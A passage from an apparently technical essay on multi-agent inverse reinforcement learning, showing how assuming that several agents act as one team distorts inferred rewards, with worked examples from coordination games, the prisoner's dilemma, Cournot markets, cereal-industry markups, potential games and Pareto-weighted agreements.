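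Le and colleagues also trained policies for ten defenders on tracking data from 45 professional soccer matches. Inferring roles substantially reduced the distance between predicted and actual positions. Separate policies for the players did almost as well as one central policy. This is good evidence that roles help predict movement, but there was no long-term reward for measuring how well the policies defended.

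The predators all followed one convention, and only the role labels were missing. Relabelling the agents can't turn left–left into right–right, so separating left-going teams from right-going ones would take a hidden variable for the whole team, not this kind of role assignment. Le and colleagues also built the convention into the experts' reward by training each predator with a reward only for reaching its own side of the prey. An observer could correctly infer that one of these experts wants to be on the right, but would be wrong to treat that as a requirement of the hunt, which only needs a predator on each side.

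Seo and Unhelkar's method, DTIL, gives each team member a hidden subtask. The member chooses its next subtask based on the current one and what it observes. Seo and Unhelkar report that DTIL modelled varied team behaviour better than earlier methods, but someone has to list the possible subtasks beforehand. DTIL also wouldn't solve the one-round left–right game, because each member draws its first subtask separately. Members fitted to an even mixture of conventions would again fail to coordinate half the time. With more rounds, they could observe each other and adjust.

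### Using the symmetries of the task

Swapping the labels "left" and "right" does not change the original game. An observer who knows this can require left–left and right–right to have the same reward. The 95%–5% split then does not affect the inferred reward, which depends only on how often the agents match.

Hu and colleagues used symmetries for a different purpose, training agents to cooperate with partners they have never met. The usual method, *self-play*, trains two agents together to maximize their joint return $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$, and they can settle on any convention that works for them. Their alternative, *other-play*, maximizes

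$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big],$$

where $\phi$ is a relabelling chosen at random from those that leave the game unchanged. An agent therefore has to do well with a partner that may have broken the ties differently.

In the left–right game, every joint policy scores 0.5 on this objective, since half of the relabellings reverse the partner's choice. Other-play helps when some option is not interchangeable with any other. In Hu and colleagues' example, two agents each choose one of ten levers and get no reward unless they choose the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random get 0.11 on average, so they do better if both choose the tenth. An observer who saw them do this and assumed a controller would wrongly infer that the tenth lever's reward is at least as high as the others', when they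 chose it because no other lever gave the same reward.

The researchers also tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. The players can see each other's cards but not their own, and must rely on hints. The symmetry here is that one can swap the card colours without changing the game. The average scores were as follows:

| Training | With the training partner | With independently trained partners |
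|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play plus card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play plus card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods score almost the same with the training partner, so a team's success doesn't show how arbitrary its conventions are. Card prediction, in which agents also learn to tell whether their cards are playable, doesn't use symmetry, but it helped more than other-play did on its own. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with an agent trained by both methods and 9.15 with an earlier self-play agent.

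Other-play can also produce ties. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows this with essentially a two-round left–right game in which a mismatch costs 1. The agents choose at random in round one and then see each other's choice. If they matched, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. The expected total is 0.5 under either rule, but −0.5 if one agent repeats and the other switches. Some training runs learned to repeat and others learned to switch.

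Treutlein and colleagues fixed this by having every agent use the same arbitrary scoring function to choose among the optimal policies. They consider the fix unsatisfactory because agreeing on an arbitrary function is itself a prior arrangement. A shared bias towards simple rules might favour repeating, but some games have no plausible tie-breaker.

Finding the symmetries is also computationally hard, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. They avoid the search by training a series of agents, each learning to respond to the one below it. Hu and colleagues had tried this kind of reasoning in Hanabi without success, but Cui and colleagues got competitive results by training all the levels at once.

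By Hu and colleagues' definition, a symmetry must leave the reward, transitions and observations unchanged. An observer doing IRL can't check that the reward is unchanged, because it is still trying to infer the reward. If the agents prefer the left, perhaps because the road is smoother there, an observer who assumes symmetry will never learn of that preference.

### Comparing several teams

Observing other teams can provide the missing evidence. Suppose one team always goes left, another always goes right, and both are team-optimal for the same reward. The first team's behaviour implies that left–left is worth at least as much as right–right, and the second's implies the reverse, so the two must be equal. This works only if the observer keeps the teams' recordings separate.

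If every team goes left, the observer needs to know whether the teams chose independently. Ten teams that broke a tie independently would rarely all choose left, so a real preference would be a much better explanation. But ten British drivers all keep left because they follow a shared convention, so their agreement doesn't support the same inference.

Comparing teams can also mislead if some have settled on the worse option. If the reward is 10 for left–left and 7 for right–right, an observer who sees teams of both kinds and assumes they are all optimal will conclude that the two rewards are equal. The share of teams choosing each option doesn't measure the difference in reward either. In Claus and Boutilier's three-action game, agents were less likely to reach 10 when the penalty was larger, although the rewards for matching stayed at 10 and 2.

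An observer who can rearrange the teams can run a better test. The observer pairs an agent from a team that has gone left for 20 rounds with an agent from a team that has gone right for 20, and the two play together by fictitious play. The agent used to going right switches after 15 mismatches, whereas the agent used to going left would switch only after 29. Both therefore end up going left, which shows the observer that left has the higher reward.

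## What the inferred reward becomes when agents are self-interested

All the agents in the left–right game want the same reward, even those who have settled on the worse option. Self-interested agents mislead an observer in a different way, because they ignore how their actions affect other agents' rewards, which a team would take into account. Such an effect is called an *externality*. For example, a driver who pushes into a queue saves a minute but delays everyone behind. An observer who assumes the drivers are a team has to infer a reward under which pushing in is best for the team despite that delay.

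### How an ignored externality changes the reward

Suppose each agent $i$ chooses a number $a_i$, such as a speed or a quantity, and the rewards change smoothly with these choices. A self-interested agent adjusts its action until a small change no longer affects its own reward. A team adjusts each action until a small change no longer affects the sum of the rewards:

$$\text{self-interest: }\ \frac{\partial R^i}{\partial a_i}=0,\qquad\quad \text{team: }\ \frac{\partial R^i}{\partial a_i}+\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\partial R^j}{\partial a_i}=0 .$$

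The extra term in the team's condition is the externality of a small increase in $a_i$. Call it $e_i$. At a Nash equilibrium the first term is zero, so the true total still changes at the rate $e_i$. Unless $e_i$ is zero, the true total fails the team's condition, and the observer must find another total $\hat R$ that passes:

$$\hat R=\sum_j R^j+g,\qquad \frac{\partial g}{\partial a_i}=-e_i\ \text{ at the observed actions.}$$

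The correction $g$ makes an action look more rewarding than it is if the action harms others, and less rewarding if it helps them. In a Markov game the same argument applies to long-run values instead of immediate rewards.

As an example of an action that helps others, suppose $n$ neighbours share a path. Each spends $x_i$ hours clearing it, at a personal cost of $x_i^2/2$, and every hour is worth $b$ to each neighbour. A self-interested neighbour works $b$ hours, whereas a team would have each neighbour work $nb$ hours. An observer who knows the cost of effort and assumes the neighbours act as a team concludes that an hour of clearing is worth only $b$ to the whole street, or $b/n$ to each neighbour. With ten neighbours, the inferred value is a tenth of the true value.

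The behaviour determines only the slope of the correction, which goes into whichever part of the reward the observer has left free to vary. Suppose a pedestrian crosses in front of a waiting car. Crossing in $t$ seconds causes the pedestrian $(8-t)^2$ units of discomfort and the driver $w$ units per second. A self-interested pedestrian takes 8 seconds, while a team minimising total discomfort would take $8-w/2$. An observer who already knows the pedestrian's discomfort and assumes the two act as a team must conclude that $w=0$, meaning the driver doesn't mind waiting. The error falls on the driver's reward even though only the pedestrian made a choice.

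### Mutual defection read as a team's choice

The same thing happens when agents choose between separate actions, as in this prisoner's dilemma.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 (total 6) | 0, 5 (total 5) |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 (total 5) | 1, 1 (total 2) |

Defecting raises a player's own payoff by 2 if the other cooperates and by 1 if the other defects, so two self-interested players both defect. It lowers the other player's payoff by 3 in the first case and by 4 in the second. An observer who sees mutual defection and assumes the players are acting optimally as a team must infer a reward that ranks it at least as high as the other three outcomes, although mutual defection has the lowest total payoff and mutual cooperation has the highest.

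Suppose the observer explains the behaviour by adding a bonus $b$ for each defection. The total rewards become 6 for mutual cooperation, $5+b$ for a single defection and $2+2b$ for mutual defection, so mutual defection is best only if $b$ is at least 3. A second defection lowers the other player's payoff by 4 and raises the defector's by 1, and the bonus has to make up the difference.

If the players sometimes cooperate by mistake, the inferred ranking becomes the exact reverse of the true one. If each player independently defects 90% of the time, mutual defection makes up 81% of the recordings, each kind of single defection 9%, and mutual cooperation 1%. Under the softmax model of a team, the inferred reward for mutual defection is then higher than that for a single defection by $\ln 9/\beta$, or about $2.20/\beta$, and higher than that for mutual cooperation by $\ln 81/\beta$, or about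 $4.39/\beta$.

An observer whose prior is correct can still infer the wrong payoffs. If Lin and colleagues' Bayesian method takes the true payoffs as its prior, with equal uncertainty about every entry, the nearest totals that satisfy the team condition are 4.5 for all four outcomes. Each player's inferred payoff is then 2.25 for both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so the observer wrongly concludes that the players have nothing to gain from cooperating.

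An observer who assumes equilibrium can keep the true payoffs, and it doesn't matter much which equilibrium. When a player has an action that is always worse, as cooperating is here, the Nash and correlated equilibria of a two-by-two game shrink to the same single point, as Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026) note in *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*. (This game and the next also have a *potential function*, a single function that rises whenever an agent gains by changing its own action, but it is not the sum of the rewards.)

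### Two firms that seem to have a negative cost

In a Cournot duopoly, two firms choose their outputs $q_1$ and $q_2$ at the same time, and the price depends on the total, $Q=q_1+q_2$. Suppose the price is $100-Q$ and each unit costs 10 to make. Firm 1's profit is $(90-q_1-q_2)\,q_1$. For a given $q_2$, this is highest when $90-2q_1-q_2=0$. Firm 2 has the same condition with the labels swapped, so each firm sells 30 units. The price is 40 and each firm earns 900.

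A single owner of both firms would maximize $(90-Q)\,Q$ by selling a total of 45 units at a price of 55, for a profit of 2,025 instead of 1,800. Separate firms sell more than the amount that maximizes their joint profit because an extra unit lowers the price by 1 on every unit sold, and each firm counts the loss on its own 30 units but not on its rival's 30.

Now suppose an observer knows the demand curve, sees 60 units sold, and wants to infer the unit cost $\hat c$. If the observer assumes that the firms maximize joint profit, $(100-Q-\hat c)\,Q$, then $100-2Q-\hat c=0$, and

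$$\hat c=100-2\times 60=-20 .$$

The estimated cost per unit is −20, which is the true cost of 10 minus the externality of 30. The firms therefore behave like a team that receives 20 for every unit it makes.

With $n$ firms, a price of $a-Q$ and a unit cost of $c$, each firm sells $(a-c)/(n+1)$. An extra unit from one firm lowers the price on everything that the other $n-1$ firms sell, so the bias is

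$$\hat c-c=-\frac{(a-c)(n-1)}{n+1}.$$

The fraction $(n-1)/(n+1)$ equals $1-2/(n+1)$, so it is zero for one firm and rises towards 1 as the number of firms grows. With $a=100$ and $c=10$, the numbers are as follows.

| Firms | Each firm sells | Price | Sold by any one firm's rivals | Inferred unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 55 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 30 | −20 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 45 | −35 |
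| 9 | 9 | 19 | 72 | −62 |

As the number of firms grows, each rival sells less, so an extra unit does less harm to any one of them. But there are more rivals, and the total harm rises. The error is therefore largest in a crowded market where the price is close to cost and the firms are least like a team.

A negative cost estimate would alert most observers to a problem, but with two firms the estimate is negative only if the true cost is below a quarter of $a$. If the true cost were 50, each firm would sell about 16.7 units and the observer would infer a plausible cost of 33.3.

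### Costs inferred under collusion and competition

Economists who study market power meet this problem in practice, because they can usually see prices and quantities but not costs. Bresnahan (1982), in *The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified*, describes the firms' conduct with a single number $\lambda$. If the price falls by $s$ for each extra unit sold, then

$$P=MC+\lambda\,s\,Q,$$

where $MC$ is the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. Perfect competition, in which firms take the price as given, has $\lambda=0$. A Cournot market of $n$ equal firms has $\lambda=1/n$, and a cartel has $\lambda=1$. To make the team assumption is to set $\lambda$ to 1 before looking at the data.

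Bresnahan shows that a cartel with low costs and a competitive industry with higher costs can produce the same price and quantity, and that observing changes in demand may not be enough to distinguish them. In the duopoly above, if $a$ changes from month to month, the observed price is always $10+Q/2$. Each row of the next table fits the prices and quantities in all of those months.

| Assumed conduct | $\lambda$ | Marginal cost that fits | Output after demand becomes steeper |
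|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect competition | 0 | $10+Q/2$ | 60 |
| Cournot duopoly | 1/2 | 10 | 50 |
| Cartel | 1 | $10-Q/2$ | about 43 |

The last column shows Bresnahan's solution, which is to rotate the demand curve instead of shifting it. A change in the price of a substitute might do this. Suppose buyers become less sensitive to price, so demand changes from $100-Q$ to $160-2Q$. Both curves pass through the observed point of 60 units at a price of 40. Competitive firms keep producing 60 units, because neither the price nor their cost at that output has changed. Firms with market power cut output, and a cartel cuts it most.

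Without such a rotation, an observer can still report a range. *Identification and Estimation of Firms' Marginal Cost Functions* (Rosen, 2005) allows for a set of possible decision rules instead of assuming one. In the duopoly, if $\lambda$ can be anywhere from 0 to 1, 60 units at a price of 40 would put the marginal cost between −20 and 40, which is a wide range but includes the true value.

The breakfast cereal industry shows how large the difference can be with real data. Nevo (2001), in *Measuring Market Power in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry*, estimated the demand for 25 brands in up to 65 American cities over 20 quarters, and then asked what costs would make the observed prices optimal. If $s(p)$ lists the brands' market shares at prices $p$, the markups are

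$$p-mc=\Omega^{-1}s(p).$$

The entry of $\Omega$ for brands $j$ and $r$ measures how much a higher price for $j$ changes sales of $r$, but it is set to zero when different firms own the two brands, because the owner of $j$ ignores the effect on $r$. To assume collusion, the economist replaces those zeros with the effects on sales and keeps the same price and sales data.

Nevo calculated margins, the share of the price above marginal cost, under three assumptions about who sets prices. The median margins also depend on the demand model. The simpler model, logit, implies that if Lucky Charms becomes more expensive, its buyers switch to other brands in proportion to those brands' market shares. In the fuller model, they can favour similar cereals such as Froot Loops.

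| Who sets the prices | Margin, fuller demand model | Margin, logit |
|---|---|---|
| A separate firm for each brand | 35.8% | 33.6% |
| The existing firms, each for all its own brands | 42.2% | 35.8% |
| One decision maker for all 25 brands | 72.6% | 41.9% |

Under the fuller model, marginal cost is about 58 cents of each dollar of price if the existing firms compete, but about 27 cents if they collude. As in the duopoly, an observer who assumes the firms act as a team attributes low prices to low costs. Accounting data put the actual margin at roughly 46%. This is within the 95% interval for competition between the existing firms (29.1% to 55.8%) and below the interval for full collusion (62.2% to 97.2%), so Nevo rejected full collusion.

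The conclusion depends on the demand model. Under logit demand, collusion among all brands on the market predicts a margin of 54.0%, and Nevo acknowledges that the same test could not have rejected collusion. The test also did not rule out partial collusion. *The Evolution of Pricing Behavior in the RTE Cereal Industry* (Michel and Weiergraeber, 2018) found partial coordination early in its data. After a merger in 1993, median margins rose from 20.8% to 38.1% above the competitive level, and coordination later broke down completely.

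The team assumption can be right one year and wrong the next if firms change their conduct. *Competition and Collusion in the American Automobile Industry* (1987) tests whether the unusual car market of 1955 was a temporary price war by keeping the hypotheses about cost and demand fixed and changing only the assumption about firms' conduct. An analyst who assumed collusion throughout would mistake a price war for a fall in costs. If the duopolists colluded one year and competed the next, their inferred cost would drop from 10 to −20 even though their actual cost had not changed.

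### Acting on the inferred reward

A controller that maximizes the inferred reward acts on the error in it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players who defected 90% of the time averaged a total of 2.58 per round because they occasionally cooperated. A controller using the reward inferred from them would make both players defect every time, reducing the total to 2. The same reward would lead a planner to reject an enforceable agreement to cooperate, even though the agreement would raise the total to 6.

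In the duopoly, a controller that uses a unit cost of −20 sells 60 units, the same total as the separate firms. The table shows how the firms' true combined profit changes with the demand intercept $a$.

| Demand intercept | Best possible profit | Two self-interested firms | Controller using a cost of −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 3,600 | 3,200 | 3,375 |
| 100 | 2,025 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 40 | 225 | 200 | 0 |
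| 30 | 100 | 89 | −125 |

When demand rises, the controller does somewhat better than the firms it learned from. When demand falls, self-interested firms cut back because they know what production costs them, while the controller keeps selling at or below cost. (Buyers benefit from the lower prices, so this is a failure only by the firms' own rewards.)

The mistake is even clearer without the externality. Suppose the firms move to separate towns, where neither has a rival and each faces a price of $100-q$. Left alone, each firm would sell 45 units and earn its maximum profit of 2,025. The controller would make each one sell 60 and earn 1,800.

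A single agent can also lose by planning with the inferred reward. Bergerault and colleagues consider a *leader*, who commits to a policy first, and a *follower*, who responds, and they measure an inferred reward by how much the leader loses by planning with it. Suppose firm 1 can now announce its output first and takes firm 2's cost to be −20. Expecting high output from firm 2, it sells only 30 units and earns 900. If it had known the true cost, it would have sold 45, firm 2 would have cut back to 22.5, and firm 1 would have earned 1,012.5.

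### Predicting well with the wrong reward

Someone who only wants to predict the agents might not care whether the reward is true. In the original market, a joint-profit model with a cost of −20 predicts sales exactly. If the demand intercept rises to 130, the model predicts 75 units and the firms sell 80, which is close enough for many purposes. If the intercept falls to 40, the model predicts 30 and they sell 20. The cartel model with a marginal cost of $10-Q/2$ is exactly right at every intercept and fails only when the slope of demand changes. So a team model can pass a demanding test on new data even though the firms are not a team.

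Researchers who predict how people walk and drive have argued about this. Kretzschmar and colleagues and Pfeiffer and colleagues modelled people walking indoors around a robot as though one planner were moving everybody. Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2020), in *Diversity in Action*, object that such models give all the agents one "brain", with instant communication and a common reward, which is "an overly altruistic view of the world". In their simulated zebra crossing, a pedestrian who values the car's progress speeds up at the start, while one who doesn't keeps to a comfortable pace. A fully cooperative model would make the pedestrian and the driver share all their rewards, and Muench and colleagues want to allow for anything in between. (*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2025 paper, tries to estimate each agent's concern for others from its behaviour.)

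Their main experiment, however, tested coordination rather than self-interest. Two simulated walkers shared a reward that penalized distance from the goal, effort, and any failure to balance each other's movements, with weights of 0.2, 1 and 3. A central controller and two separate decision makers produced practically the same average paths, which supports the defence. But under the controller, each walker compensated whenever the other strayed, so each walker's actions varied 1.9 times as much as with separate decision makers. When Muench and colleagues analysed the controller's trajectories as though separate agents had produced them, they inferred weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.6, about half the true values, because separate agents with lower weights would also behave more variably.

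They did not try the reverse, fitting the centralized model to separate agents, but a one-step version with only the last two penalties shows what would happen. If the walkers choose movements $u_1$ and $u_2$ separately, neither can compensate for the other's random error, so their movements are independent. A controller would produce independent movements only if it put no weight on balance. The observer therefore infers a weight of 0 instead of 3 on balance and 4 instead of 1 on effort. This model would reproduce the movements perfectly but omit the balance penalty, which was the walkers' only reason to pay attention to each other.

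The externality error arises in methods that don't split the joint problem, such as Lin and colleagues' cooperative method. The objection about altruism therefore doesn't apply to Natarajan and colleagues' traffic experiment, which split the inference by junction. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (2023) criticizes that experiment for the opposite fault, that agents ignore their teammates during reward learning.

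Driving research often simplifies in another way, by treating other road users as moving obstacles on fixed paths. Neumeyer, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2021), in *General-Sum Multi-Agent Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, tested how well a model can predict behavior under this kind of false assumption. They simulated two agents approaching a crossing, each with a reward weight of −8 on being close to the other. The weights inferred with the obstacle model were −6.1 and −6.3, compared with −7.1 and −7.3 for a model of two interacting agents. On new trajectories from the same setting, the obstacle model predicted almost as well as the true reward, and far better than a model with no interaction.

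Neumeyer and colleagues then rewarded agent 1 for getting agent 2 to a certain place, and rewarded agent 2 for staying near agent 1. Agent 1 walked to the place and agent 2 followed. The true weight on agent 1's goal was 25. The interacting model inferred 23.9, but the obstacle model could not learn the weight and left it at zero, because it assumed that nothing agent 1 did would change agent 2's path. In a third setting, one agent had to push the other towards a goal by approaching it. With the weights from the obstacle model, the agent that should have pushed stood still.

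## When a group can be treated as one decision maker

In the duopoly, an observer who assumed joint profit maximization inferred the wrong cost because each firm ignored the harm it did to the other. If the firms sell in separate towns, neither harms the other, and the same observer sees each sell 45 units and correctly infers a cost of 10. So the team assumption is harmless when no agent's choices affect the others' rewards. When choices do affect others' rewards, the assumption can still be right if the agents want the same thing or are held to an agreement. In some games, a single-planner model also fits the behavior of self-interested agents perfectly, but the inferred reward then has a different meaning.

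### A shared reward

A group can most clearly be treated as one decision maker when its members share one reward and have coordinated successfully. A shared reward alone isn't enough, since hunters who pool their catch can still get stuck hunting hare when they would do better hunting stag together. The observer must also limit the imagined planner to joint policies that the members could carry out using only what each of them observes. Under these conditions, the inferred reward describes what every member wants, apart from the ambiguity that also affects single-agent IRL.

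Agents may also share a goal because they care about each other. If two hunters keep their own catches but each values the other's dinner as much as their own, both want to maximize the total value of the two dinners. An observer who models them as a team is right that they share this goal, but still can't tell which hunter likes stag.

### Self-interested agents who act like a planner

In 1996 Monderer and Shapley introduced *potential games*, in which self-interested agents can behave as though they were all maximizing one function. A function $\Phi$ of the joint action is an *exact potential* if, whenever one agent changes its action, $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as that agent's own reward:

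$$R^i(a_i',a_{-i})-R^i(a_i,a_{-i})=\Phi(a_i',a_{-i})-\Phi(a_i,a_{-i})\quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions, which stay the same. The prisoner's dilemma from the previous section has such a potential. We can set it to 0 when both players cooperate. If player 1 defects, that player's payoff rises from 3 to 5, so the potential rises to 2. If player 2 then also defects, player 2's payoff rises from 0 to 1, so the potential rises to 3.

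| Outcome | Total payoff | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 0 |
| One defects | 5 | 2 |
| Both defect | 2 | 3 |

Any change that benefits the agent making it raises the potential. A joint action with the highest potential is therefore a Nash equilibrium. If there are finitely many joint actions, agents who keep making profitable changes one at a time must eventually stop, and they stop at an equilibrium. In this game they stop at mutual defection, which a planner would also choose if its reward were the potential. So an observer who assumes that a planner chose the actions can explain them perfectly with a reward that ranks the outcomes in the reverse order of the players' total payoffs.

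This is possible because each agent's payoff is the potential plus a term that depends only on what the others do (Yildiz, 2024, *Potential Games*). Player 1's payoff here is the potential plus 3 if player 2 cooperates, and the potential minus 2 if player 2 defects. That difference of 5 matters a great deal to player 1, but player 1 can't change it, so it doesn't affect what player 1 does, and an observer can't infer it from player 1's behaviour.

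The duopoly also has a potential:

$$\Phi=90(q_1+q_2)-q_1^2-q_2^2-q_1q_2 .$$

When either firm changes its output, $\Phi$ changes at the same rate as that firm's profit, which for firm 1 is $90-2q_1-q_2$. The firms' joint profit has the same formula as $\Phi$, except that it subtracts $2q_1q_2$ instead of $q_1q_2$. To see the difference, suppose firm 1 starts out alone in the market and the firms then take turns choosing their best responses.

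| | Firm 1 sells | Firm 2 sells | Potential | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 alone | 45 | 0 | 2,025 | 2,025 |
| Firm 2 responds | 45 | 22.5 | 2,531 | 1,519 |
| Firm 1 responds | 33.75 | 22.5 | 2,658 | 1,898 |
| Where they end up | 30 | 30 | 2,700 | 1,800 |

The potential rises at every step, while joint profit goes down, up and down again.

When the firms sell equal amounts, the potential simplifies to $90Q-\tfrac34Q^2$. This is also the joint profit of a cartel with a marginal cost of $10-Q/2$, which is why that false model fitted the duopoly's prices and quantities at every demand intercept. The model failed when the slope of demand changed, because its cost included part of the demand curve.

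The potential doesn't measure anybody's welfare. Joint profit is highest when the firms sell 45 units in total, and the combined benefit to firms and buyers is highest at 90, where the price equals the cost. The potential is highest at 60, the total that two self-interested firms choose to sell. A planner who used it to measure what the market's participants want would therefore conclude that their current behavior is already best.

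### Why a good fit is not evidence of a team

*Revealed preference* tests check whether any reward could explain a set of choices made under different prices and budgets. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes such a test for agents at a Nash equilibrium of a game with a concave potential. The test uses a linear program to check whether some potential fits all the choices. With one agent, this is the standard test of whether a consumer is maximizing a utility function. If there are several agents, the choices of a planner who maximized the potential within each agent's separate budget would have to satisfy the same inequalities as the equilibrium choices. The test can reject some data, but it can't distinguish self-interested agents from such a planner.

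The same work suggests using the test to detect "malicious cooperation" among agents moving around a field of sensors. In its example, harmless agents choose their positions at random, so the test could distinguish them from purposeful agents. But intruders who each cared only about avoiding detection themselves could also pass the test.

Not every game has a potential. With smooth rewards, a game between two firms has one only if an extra unit from either firm changes the other's gain from producing more by the same amount. In the duopoly, both effects are −1. Yildiz shows that in a slightly different prisoner's dilemma, raising one player's payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 2 removes the exact potential. The game still has an *ordinal* potential, which rises whenever an agent gains by changing its action, though not necessarily by the same amount. A planner maximizing the ordinal potential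 would have both players defect, so an observer could still mistake them for a team.

But self-interested agents don't always reach the highest potential. In the original stag hunt, the potential is 1 if both hunt stag, 0 if they differ and 2 if both hunt hare. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium and is better for both players, but it has a lower potential than both hunting hare. An observer who sees two self-interested hunters go for stag and assumes a planner chose for both must infer a reward that ranks both hunting stag highest. That ranking agrees with the true total payoffs, but only because the hunters happened to settle on the better equilibrium. In the duopoly, the firms can't settle below the highest potential, because the potential has a single peak.

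### Potentials in Markov games

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, extend the idea to games with many steps. In these games, when one agent changes its policy, the potential must change by as much as that agent's long-run value. They prove that if each agent keeps adjusting its policy in the direction that most improves its own value, the agents get close to a Nash equilibrium. It may not be the equilibrium with the highest potential, and finding that one generally takes more than separate learning. *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games* (2022) notes that the usual optimization tools need a model of the game and central coordination.

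A game can have a potential in every state and still have none overall. In an example from Leonardos and colleagues, agent A gets 2 per step in one state and nothing in the other, while agent B gets the reverse. These rewards don't depend on the agents' actions, so each state taken alone has a trivial potential. But the game stays in the same state if the agents choose the same action and moves to the other if they choose differently. In either state, one agent wants to match and the other wants to differ, so at equilibrium both choose at random.

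An observer who assumed that a planner controlled both agents would see all four joint actions and infer that they were equally good, and therefore that the state did not matter. The total reward is indeed 2 in both states, but each agent's own reward depends only on the state.

Leonardos and colleagues prove that a potential in every state is enough if the agents' actions don't affect which state comes next. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) gives another condition that suits vehicles better. Each agent has its own part of the state, such as its position, that only its own actions can change. The rewards at each step must also have a potential that depends on these positions.

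Traffic can fit this description. In *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), each driver's reward combines private terms, such as keeping to a desired speed, with penalties for getting too close to other cars. If a near miss lowers both drivers' rewards equally, the potential includes that penalty once for each pair of cars, while the drivers' total reward includes it twice. Suppose self-interested drivers reach the highest potential, and a near miss lowers each driver's reward by 8. An observer who knows the private terms and assumes the drivers maximize their total reward would infer a penalty of 8 for the pair, or 4 for each driver. An observer who also knows the drivers are self-interested would get 8 from the same calculation but correctly interpret it as each driver's own penalty.

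### Agreements between agents who want different things

Agents with different rewards can agree on a joint policy. A sensible agreement is *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that no other available policy would make one agent better off without making another worse off. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) gave the classic argument for representing a group's preferences by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Natarajan and colleagues used this form for their mediator.

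Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show geometrically why the form works. In their example, Alice and Bob have bought a robot to divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Each policy is a point on a graph, with Alice's expected reward on one axis and Bob's on the other. If the robot can also choose between policies by lottery, the points fill in a convex shape. At any Pareto-efficient point, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

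The lottery matters because, without it, a Pareto-efficient outcome may not maximize any weighted sum. If half a cake were worth only 14, for example, an even split would still be Pareto-efficient, but its weighted sum would always be 14. One person must have a weight of at least one half, so giving that person the whole cake would contribute at least 15 to the sum.

With the original values, the robot divides the cake evenly if Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, and otherwise gives it all to one person. An observer who already knows how much Alice and Bob like cake therefore learns only a range for the weights. As with the traffic junctions, an observer who doesn't know how much they like it can't separate Alice's weight, which economists read as bargaining power, from the scale of her reward.

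Observing more such choices wouldn't supply the missing scale. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) take one from outside the choices, by first ranking riskless options by the unweighted sum of individual utilities. They show that anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must then use a weighted version of that sum.

### Weights that shift when beliefs differ

Harsanyi's form also requires the members to agree on how likely each outcome is. Critch and Russell, developing an idea from *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), suppose that Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, but both prefer a policy that gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each expects $0.9\times30=27$ from this policy, compared with 20 from an even split. The policy is in effect a bet, and a robot that applied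 fixed weights after seeing the cake could not give both of them an expected 27.

Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-efficient policy must multiply each person's weight by the probability that the person assigned to what the robot has since observed. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight is multiplied by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Alice then has 90% of the total weight, and the robot gives her the cake. If Alice and Bob had held the same beliefs, both weights would have been multiplied by the same number and their ratio would have stayed fixed, which is Harsanyi's case.

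The shift takes longer when the disagreement is milder. Suppose a new cake arrives each day, and Alice thinks 60% of cakes are red while Bob thinks 40% are. After one red cake, Alice has 60% of the weight and the robot still divides the cake evenly. After a second red cake, she has about 69% and the robot gives her the whole cake. An observer who assumed fixed weights would need another explanation for why the robot treated the two red cakes differently, and might conclude that Alice had become hungrier.

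### When enforcement disappears

After two red cakes, Bob might regret having agreed to the policy. Critch and Russell note that such contracts work only if the parties are still willing to uphold them after losing their bets. Bob cannot back out as long as the robot controls the cake, but many groups have no such robot.

Repeated play can sustain an agreement between self-interested agents. Suppose two players face the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with a discount factor of 0.9, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Cooperating forever brings 3 per round, for a discounted total of 30. Defecting brings 5 at once and then 1 per round, for a discounted total of 14. So both cooperate, as they would at any discount factor of at least one half. A contract could have the same effect in a single round by fining defectors more than 2.

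The observer sees only cooperation and, assuming a team, correctly infers that mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff. But the observer would be wrong to conclude that the players will act as a team elsewhere. If they meet for one last round, or a court cancels the contract, both will defect. An observer who didn't know about a fine could also mistake its effect for a dislike of defecting. The principal in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) avoids that error because it sets the payments itself, and it learns what the agents want from how they react to those payments.

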